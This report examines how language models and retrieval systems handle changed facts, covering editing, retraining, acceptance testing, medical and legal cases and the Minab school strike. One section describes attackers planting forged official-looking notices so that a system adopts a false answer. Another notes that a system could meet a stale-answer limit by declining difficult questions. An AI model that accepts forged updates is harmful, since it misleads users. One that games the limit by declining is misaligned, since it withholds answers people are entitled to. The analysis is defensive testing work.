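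Anand then ran a search that returned a correct document, a stale one and a deliberately misleading one for every question. Accuracy was 59% before editing, 45% after the MEMIT edits and 47% after the LoRA edits. The documents were the same each time, so the drop in accuracy came from the changes to the model.

This damage barely showed on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, where the LoRA model's score did not change and the MEMIT model's fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%. But the LoRA model had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, and random changes that hurt prediction almost as much did nearly as much harm to its use of passages. The MEMIT result is stronger evidence because MEMIT hurt text prediction far less. Most of the edits inserted false statements, and true updates might do less damage. A second dataset gave results in the same direction but had only 66 test facts.

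After 1,000 edits with their published settings, three of the five combinations of model and method in the study scored no better than guessing on MMLU, though they still scored perfectly on the editing test. An operator who checks only whether the edits worked could therefore deploy a model that can do little besides recall the edited facts.

A thousand edits is also a small number. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) turned changes in Wikidata from February to July 2024 into 506,035 questions, or about 3,350 a day. Many of these are about added facts, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral adviser, rather than changed ones, and no operator needs all of them. But at this scale, retrieval and further fine-tuning could both do better than editing.

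### Keeping the old answer as history

An edit that corrects an error should remove the old value, but an edit that records a change should keep it so that the model can still answer questions about the past.

Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built the AToKE benchmark to test this in *History Matters*. It has 8,820 series of dated facts, such as the teams a footballer has played for, each starting with the latest value that GPT-J could recall. They edited the next value into a model, then asked it about both the new fact and the old one. Some questions named a period, and others used words such as "previous".

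After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer to almost every dated question about the new period, but gave the old answer to only 2.4% of dated questions about the old period, compared with 2.2% after a MEMIT edit. After several successive edits to the same fact, models edited with either method scored only about 0.3% on the earlier values.

Yin and colleagues had included the period in the sentences used for editing, so a lack of dates doesn't explain the loss. ROME's design may explain it. ROME takes the key from the end of the subject's name, and these models process text from left to right. In "Who was prime minister of Hungary in 2019?", the year comes after "Hungary" and so cannot affect the key. The layer returns the vector built to produce "Magyar" whatever year follows. A year placed before the name could change the key, but ROME averages over random opening texts so that the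 edit works after any of them. MEMIT's definition of a valid set of edits rules out two values for the same subject and relation, so its user would have to treat "prime minister in 2019" and "prime minister now" as different relations.

Yin and colleagues' remedy, METO, edits the old and new facts into the model together, each with its time period, and trains the model to predict the period from the fact. METO raised the score on questions about the old fact that specify a time to 20% with ROME and 30% with MEMIT.

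Further training on text has done much better. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B the AToKE facts in two stages. For each change, they wrote two sentences for the old fact and two for the new, one with explicit dates and one with relative wording. A program paraphrased each sentence ten times and added questions and answers, and the model trained on the resulting 19.7 million tokens.

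The next stage used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. The preferred answer was a correct answer, and the other was the model's own answer to the same question. But after the first stage, 85.2% of the model's own answers were already correct and differed from the preferred answer only in length or wording, so ordinary DPO made these correct answers less likely too.

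Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore reversed the direction of training for those pairs. If a share *p* of all pairs has a real error, each reversed pair gets the weight p/(1 − p). For example, if 148 of 1,000 pairs have a real error, those 148 push the model towards the style of the reference answers with a weight of 1 each. The other 852 push it away with a weight of 0.174 each, which also adds up to 148. The effects of style therefore cancel at the start of training, leaving mainly the differences in fact.

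| Method | New fact, dated question | Old fact, dated question | Old fact, relative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with ROME | 100% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-J with MEMIT | 99.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| GPT-J with ROME and METO | 100% | 20.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-J with MEMIT and METO | 86.4% | 30.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama before training | 3.8% | 17.9% | 11.5% |
| Llama after training on text | 90.5% | 78.2% | 97.4% |
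| The same, then ordinary DPO | 60.8% | 82.3% | 88.7% |
| The same, then the corrected version | 98.5% | 95.4% | 99.8% |

The gap between 30.3% and 95.4% overstates the advantage of training over editing, because the models and test procedures differ and the training material included questions and answers about the old facts. Llama could recall only 17.9% of the old facts in this form before training, so it learned most of them along with the new ones. The experiment is good evidence that a model can hold both answers in one set of weights and select between them by date, but much weaker evidence that it retains an old fact it learned earlier when an operator trains it only on the new one.

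It also took a lot of text. The first stage used about 2,200 tokens for each changed fact, and the second used 44 pairs of answers. An operator has to produce this material for both the old and new values.

### Models that confirm both answers

A model can name the new office-holder and still agree that the old one is in office. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The facts covered six fields, with 25 facts per field and ten paraphrased sentences per fact. Once the models had learned the facts, the researchers replaced the answer in every sentence and continued training.

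When asked an open question, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they confirmed both. Davidson and colleagues say this is because the models had seen no text that contradicted the original fact.

A model trained to name Hungary's new prime minister can still confirm the old one, because the probabilities for each question are separate. In reply to "Who is the prime minister of Hungary?", the probabilities of all the names can't add up to more than 100%, so if training raises "Magyar" to 95%, "Orbán" can have at most 5%. But the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán the prime minister of Hungary?" are yes and no, and the probability of "yes" can stay at 90% unless the training happens to carry over from the first question to the second.

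Ordinary news text can report a new fact without saying that the old one is no longer true. An article from October 2026 about Prime Minister Magyar need not mention that Orbán's term is over, because readers know that a country has one prime minister. But readers can't always infer that a new fact replaces an old one. Two drugs can cure the same disease, so for some of Davidson and colleagues' invented facts, it may be reasonable to confirm both answers.

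They looked for the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 using the American singles chart, which changes every week. The models rejected random songs from the top ten more reliably than songs that had held the position in question a week earlier or later. The difference faded as the gap grew to five weeks. This fits the experiment with invented facts, but a model would make the same mistakes if it had learned only roughly when each song was popular.

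Davidson and colleagues also found that models learn to confirm a fact before they can produce it, and that later training on unrelated facts damages producing more than confirming. A yes-or-no question about the new value is therefore a poor test of an update. After changing the weights for Hungary's prime minister, a tester could ask:

| Question | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
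| Who is the prime minister of Hungary? | Péter Magyar | The update failed |
| Who was prime minister in July 2019? | Viktor Orbán | The update erased the history |
| Is Viktor Orbán the prime minister? | No | The model has not learned that the term ended |
| Which country does Péter Magyar govern? | Hungary | The update did not reach its consequences |
| Who is the prime minister of Slovakia? | The same as before the update | The update affected other subjects |

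### Writing text that ends the old fact

If the cause is a lack of text saying that the old fact stopped being true, the training material should include such text, for example "Viktor Orbán was prime minister of Hungary from 2010 until 9 May 2026, when Péter Magyar took office." This sentence gives both prime ministers, when each held office, and the fact that one succeeded the other. The material should also include the question of whether Orbán is prime minister, with the answer that his term ended on 9 May 2026.

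The wording of the training text may matter, because a model trained on "It is no longer true that Viktor Orbán is the prime minister of Hungary" is still trained to predict "the prime minister of Hungary" after "Viktor Orbán is". Using the past tense and an end date avoids this. Neither Davidson and colleagues nor Yamamoto and Kawahara compared such wordings. Yamamoto and Kawahara's dated sentences are closest to the recommended text, but their benchmark has no yes-or-no questions about the old value.

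Training on a fuller account of the change may also help a model learn its consequences. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that models learned new facts better from background stories than from isolated statements, across all the datasets and training methods it compared. A story about the Hungarian election would include the defeat, the handover and the new government, so it would mention the end of the old term without a separate warning. The models kept earlier updates reasonably well over five batches of updates and did not lose accuracy on MMLU.

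All this training text needs to include dates. A model trained on the undated sentence "Péter Magyar is the prime minister" will have the same problem at the next change of government.

### When to edit, retrain or retrieve

Retrieval should be the default for facts that change. An operator can add or retire a document within minutes, inspect what the model received, and undo a mistake. Retrieval was also more accurate than every weight edit in Ren and colleagues' comparison. However, it slows each answer by adding a search and a longer prompt, whereas an edited model answers as fast as before.

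Editing can use less computing time than retrieval in a busy service, but this saving is seldom available in practice. Suppose 1,000 facts change, each edit takes ten seconds of computing, and retrieval adds half a second to every answer. Editing then uses less computing time after 20,000 questions, but 1,000 edits are enough to ruin many models.

Editing and retrieval also work badly together. Anand's edited models were worse at choosing among the documents they received, which is the ability a model most needs when the store mixes old and new reports. An operator who already uses retrieval should correct the store rather than edit the weights. Editing is easiest to justify for a handful of important facts in a model that has to work offline. Even then, the operator should keep the original weights and run general tests as well as the five questions above.

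Further training suits a large set of settled changes, such as Vietnam's new provinces, in a model that people often use without search. Training on the changes together is better than training on each one as it arrives. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught models several sets of facts in sequence. After five later updates, a model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set. Mixing a sample of the earlier material into each update raised this to 84.8%. Even with this kind of replay, training in sequence left a model with 31% of 3,000 facts, compared with 61% when it trained on all of them together.

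Those facts were new rather than changed. When a fact has changed, replaying earlier material that contains a sentence like "Viktor Orbán is the prime minister" teaches the model the outdated answer again. An operator should add dates to such sentences before reusing them.

Any change to the weights also produces a file that earlier tests and approvals did not cover. Liu and colleagues' method reduces this difficulty for models whose weights are rounded to 4 bits. It stores new facts as a separate update that fits within the small gaps left by rounding, so rounding the weights again recovers the released file exactly. The operator can also remove the update by subtracting it. But the updated model is the one that answers questions, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the original approval covers it, so the operator still has to test it.

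## Judging a decision-support system where facts change

A *decision-support system* gives information or advice to someone who then acts on it, such as a doctor choosing a drug or a lawyer citing a case. A buyer who judges such a system by its overall accuracy can easily miss its failures on changed facts. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them about changed facts, and the system answers 99% of the other 950 correctly but only 60% of the 50. It gets about 970 right, or 97%, and would still have scored about 94% if it had got all 50 wrong.

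The buyer therefore needs a separate *acceptance test* for changed facts, which the system has to pass before anyone relies on it.

### List the facts that change, and how fast

The first step is to list the facts that users will act on and that can change. In a hospital, these include drug doses, first-choice treatments and each patient's current medication. The list should also record who announces each kind of change, how soon it must appear in the document store, and how long such facts usually last. If 400 facts last five years on average, about 80 will change each year, so a test that is several months old will miss dozens of changes.

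Estimates of how fast facts change depend heavily on the sample. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 16,501 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and its verdict changed for 512 of them, or a third. But another 12,122 questions had only one review, so the 512 are less than 4% of all the questions. Reviewers probably return most often to questions with new evidence, which would make a third too high for medicine in general. Four per cent is probably too low, because nobody has checked whether the verdicts on questions reviewed only once still hold.

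### Build matched old and new items

Each test item needs a question, the old answer, the new answer, the date of the change and a real document for each version. The tester should add a question about a date before the change, a similar fact that has not changed, and a false update for the forgery test described below.

Wrong options that were never correct are also useful, because they show how often the system is guessing. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from differences between successive versions of clinical guidelines. The models answered from memory, choosing between the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

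| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Either wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |

The remaining answers were invalid. GPT-5 chose the outdated advice five times as often as the two wrong answers together, so most of its errors seem to come from old knowledge. GPT-4o gave outdated advice half as often as GPT-5, but mainly because it declined to answer so many questions. When the models chose one of the four answers, GPT-4o chose the outdated one 14% of the time and GPT-5 17% of the time.

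Vladika and colleagues' test has no such control. Eight models classified claims as supported by research, refuted by it or unsettled, and gave the outdated verdict in 32.0% to 40.6% of answers. Random guessing would produce that verdict a third of the time. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones, but this is much weaker evidence of outdated memory than Guan and colleagues' results.

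Advice often changes in ways that a single right-or-wrong mark can't capture. For example, a new guideline may still recommend a drug, but only for patients over 60. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 such revisions and gave 14 models both the old recommendation and the evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes and gave clinically correct advice for 91.6%, but fully applied only 77.9%.

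Qwen3-4B, the model Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, failed to apply 41.5% of the revisions fully, but only 5.9% of its responses kept outdated content. Its incomplete answers more often left something out, such as a condition on who should get the treatment. Telling the model to put the updated evidence first lowered the share of responses with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but hardly changed how often it applied the whole revision.

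Omissions can still be dangerous. Two clinicians checked 300 responses and judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those were clinically wrong. The answer key for changed advice should therefore list each part of the advice separately, including the patients it covers, the dose and the strength of the recommendation.

### Measure each stage

A system's final score does not show whether the document store, the search or the answering model needs repair. To help find the fault, a tester can run each question with no documents, with only the old document, with only the new one, with both, and finally with the system's own search. Zeng and colleagues used three of these conditions, leaving out the new document alone and the live search.

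The stages can each look acceptable while the whole system does badly. Suppose that, for questions about changed facts, the search finds the current document 90% of the time, and an outdated rival appears beside it in 70% of those cases. The model is always right without a rival and 87.8% right with one, which is the score Qwen3-14B got when one obsolete statement joined the current one. If the model is always wrong when the current document is missing, the share of right answers is

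0.9 × (0.7 × 0.878 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.82

The search accounts for 10 of the 18 points lost, and the rival documents account for almost eight. The same formula gives the effect of each repair.

| Change to the system | Right answers on changed facts |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| The search always finds the current document | 91% |
| The store retires every outdated rival | 90% |
| Both repairs | 100% |
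| No repair, and a model that is right 44.6% of the time with a rival | 55% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 90% retrieval and 88% reading accuracy for a system that gets nearly one in five of these questions wrong.

Adding a search can make answers worse. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of medical search tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points, and the other lowered it by 3.2. In one failed case, the system found the right guideline, but a separate web search added other documents. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflicts among the documents. Rerunning the question with only the right guideline would test that explanation.

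### Set a limit on the stale-answer rate

The buyer should set the limit on stale answers before the test, based on the harm they can do. If a system answers 10,000 questions a day and 5% of them are about changed facts, a stale-answer rate of 2% on those questions means ten old answers a day. That might be tolerable for museum opening hours but not for drug doses. Each kind of fact needs its own limit, because good results on museum hours would offset bad ones on drug doses in an average.

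A strict limit on stale answers also requires many test questions. If the true stale-answer rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no stale answers in *n* independent questions is (1 − r)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, a system that gives no stale answers in 50 questions could still have a true rate of almost 6%. To show that the rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 questions with no stale answers, or 93 with at most one. To show that it is below 2%, the tester needs 149 with none.

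As in a closed-book test, these have to be separate changes. A hospital with only 30 relevant changes can't prove a 2% limit this way, so it should have someone check every answer of that kind against the current guideline.

The buyer also needs a limit on refusals. Otherwise a supplier could meet any stale-answer limit by making the system decline the difficult questions.

### Decide when the system must abstain or show both versions

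Suppose a right answer is worth one point, no answer is worth nothing, and a wrong answer costs *c* points. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above

c / (1 + c)

With *c* = 1, the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If an outdated dose does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. In the earlier example of a fact with a four-year mean lifetime, one new report made the change 95.5% likely, just above the threshold. If somebody plants a false announcement in a fifth of cases, that probability falls to 82%, and the system should not present either version as settled.

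Below the threshold, the most useful response usually gives both versions with their dates: "The 2021 guideline recommends drug A. A notice of 3 December 2026 recommends drug B. The issuing body has not confirmed it." The reader then knows what to check and whom to ask.

With simple rules, a program can show both versions whenever two retrieved documents disagree and neither has an end date, and warn the user when the newest document is older than the review date for that kind of fact. The model's judgment of whether a document is outdated is a poor trigger, since small models got this badly wrong in earlier tests.

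The tester should also count warnings on facts that have not changed. If nine in ten warnings are false, users will soon stop reading them.

### Retest after each change

The operator should repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt, the search, the ranking or the memory software. Suppliers can change a hosted model without changing its name, so the operator should also run a small set of questions every night.

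If a model learned about a change in training, it can answer correctly even when the system's search is broken, and the test can miss the fault. Each round of testing should therefore include new questions about changes that happened after the newest model's training cutoff, and the tester should recheck the answer key.

Both versions of the system should answer the same questions, so the tester can examine those on which they differ. Suppose the new version is worse on eight questions and better on two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 11% of the time, so the tester should try more questions before blaming the update.

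### Software, law and news

Software answers are easier to check than answers in other fields because a tester can run them. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had three small Llama 3 models write Python programs. For each program, the researchers told the model that a function or operator it had used was *deprecated*, meaning that its maintainers advise against using it, and asked again. All three models mostly kept using it. When the prompt also named a replacement, the programs that followed the instruction were less likely to work than those written after a warning alone.

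Bae and colleagues invented the deprecations, and some concerned basic operators that Python will almost certainly never abandon, so there was some reason to ignore them. Their scoring method is more useful. They changed each program so that the deprecated function caused an error, then ran the usual tests on it. For a real change, a buyer can install the current version of the library and run the generated code there. The tests should treat deprecation warnings as failures, since many old functions keep working for a while before their maintainers remove them.

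In law, a single change can require different answers for new and old cases. When the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, it said it was not calling into question earlier decisions that had relied on the doctrine. A system would therefore be wrong to apply *Chevron* to a new dispute or to treat every ruling based on it as void. Each legal test item needs at least two questions, one about the rule for a new case and one about whether an old ruling still stands. The test in which outdated documents reduced GPT-5.5's correct legal answers by about a quarter included only the first kind of question.

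Published figures on news answers often combine outdated answers with other faults. In a 2025 study by the EBU and the BBC, journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The 20% figure includes both invented details and outdated information, so it does not show how often answers were outdated.

A test of how a system handles recent news should also include users who already know what has happened. An assistant that names the old chancellor gives one wrong fact, but an assistant that tells a user the new chancellor never took office may talk that user out of a correct belief. The tester can mention a true recent event in the question, count how often the system denies it, and do the same with invented events. The tester needs both counts because a system that accepts every event a user mentions will never deny a true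 one.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts are higher, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives a figure of at least 175. Lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. Public knowledge of the strike therefore comes largely from unnamed officials and satellite images.

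The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. A wall had separated it from the base since 2015, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports, describes satellite images from 2018 that show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not linked to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times but no one updated that database.

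If these reports are right, the current information existed but never reached the people choosing targets. Weighing old evidence against new more carefully could not have helped them, because they had only the old information.

The role of AI is less clear. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes as a program that combines data and supports decisions about targets and weapons. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System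 for Deadly US Strike* (2026) blames the AI, but the article's summary also lists outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

Accounts of the language model's role also differ. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the targets. No public finding shows that a language model weighed an old report about the school against a new one, so the strike is not evidence of how language models handle conflicting reports.

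The Maven case is better evidence of what happens when nobody has clear responsibility for keeping data current. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it. An acceptance test would have exposed this misunderstanding. A tester could enter a site whose use had changed, put a note about the change in each system analysts use, and check whether a warning reached the person approving the target.

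Buyers may have to ask for such warnings. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them. Palantir has since begun to emphasise civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

Even rare changes matter when a system handles many cases. The images behind the Minab strike were seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites. Suppose, for illustration, that each building on a target list changes its use once every 200 years on average. Seven-year-old information would then be out of date for about 34 of every 1,000 buildings.

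### A system that one forged update can turn

If a system accepts whatever it read last, an attacker can change its answer with one forged notice. The false updates in the acceptance test should therefore include some that imitate an official source. A system that accepts 95% of the true updates and 90% of the forged ones barely distinguishes between them.

Requiring a second source blocks many forgeries but delays real changes. Suppose a store receives 500 real updates and 20 forged ones a year, and confirmation takes two days. Even if confirmation stops every forgery, waiting causes 1,000 days of outdated answers, counting each fact separately. Accepting updates at once would cause 1,200 days of false answers if staff take 60 days to discover each forgery, so waiting is slightly better. If staff discover forgeries within ten days, accepting updates at once causes at most 200 days of false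 answers and is the better choice. The system can reduce the harm from waiting by showing both versions until confirmation is complete.

The calculation treats every day of wrong answers as equally harmful, which is seldom true. An unconfirmed notice that a drug is contaminated should be enough to make a pharmacist stop and check, because a false alarm only causes a delay. An unconfirmed notice that doubles the maximum dose should change nothing until the issuing body confirms it. A military system should likewise suspend a strike after one credible note that a barracks has become a school, but a single note of the opposite change should never be enough to start one.

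An enemy could exploit that rule by describing real barracks as schools. A quick check with an independent source, such as a new satellite image, can guard against this. If the system ignored unconfirmed warnings altogether, it would ignore the true ones too.

### What human reviewers can catch

Having a person approve each answer helps only if that person has information the system lacks. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information about Minab would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. Adding reviewers who read the same old file does not add independent evidence.

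*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that outdated advice is harder to detect when a model supports it with evidence that was valid under earlier clinical standards. A doctor who checks the citations will find real studies, accurately described. Doctors who trained under the old guideline may also find the outdated answer more familiar than the current one.

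Time pressure makes this worse. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target.

Reviewers are better at noticing a missing date, two versions that disagree, or advice that conflicts with a change they have heard about. But even experts looking for errors do not always agree. The two clinicians in Zeng and colleagues' study disagreed about the clinical correctness of 14% of the responses.

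A buyer can measure how many outdated answers reviewers catch by mixing 50 known examples into their normal work. If they catch 15, their detection rate is 30%. For the system that gets 82% of changed facts right, review at that rate would reduce the share of wrong answers reaching users from 18% to about 13%, assuming reviewers catch the system's other errors equally often. Repeating the trial with the current guideline or a fresh image on the reviewer's screen would show whether better information helps more than adding reviewers.

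Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends less on whether a human or a machine decides than on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". To make that check possible, the operator has to keep a log of each answer, its time and the documents behind it. If a guideline changes on 1 June and the store receives the new version on 29 June, the hospital can use the log to find and contact every doctor who got the old advice during those four weeks.
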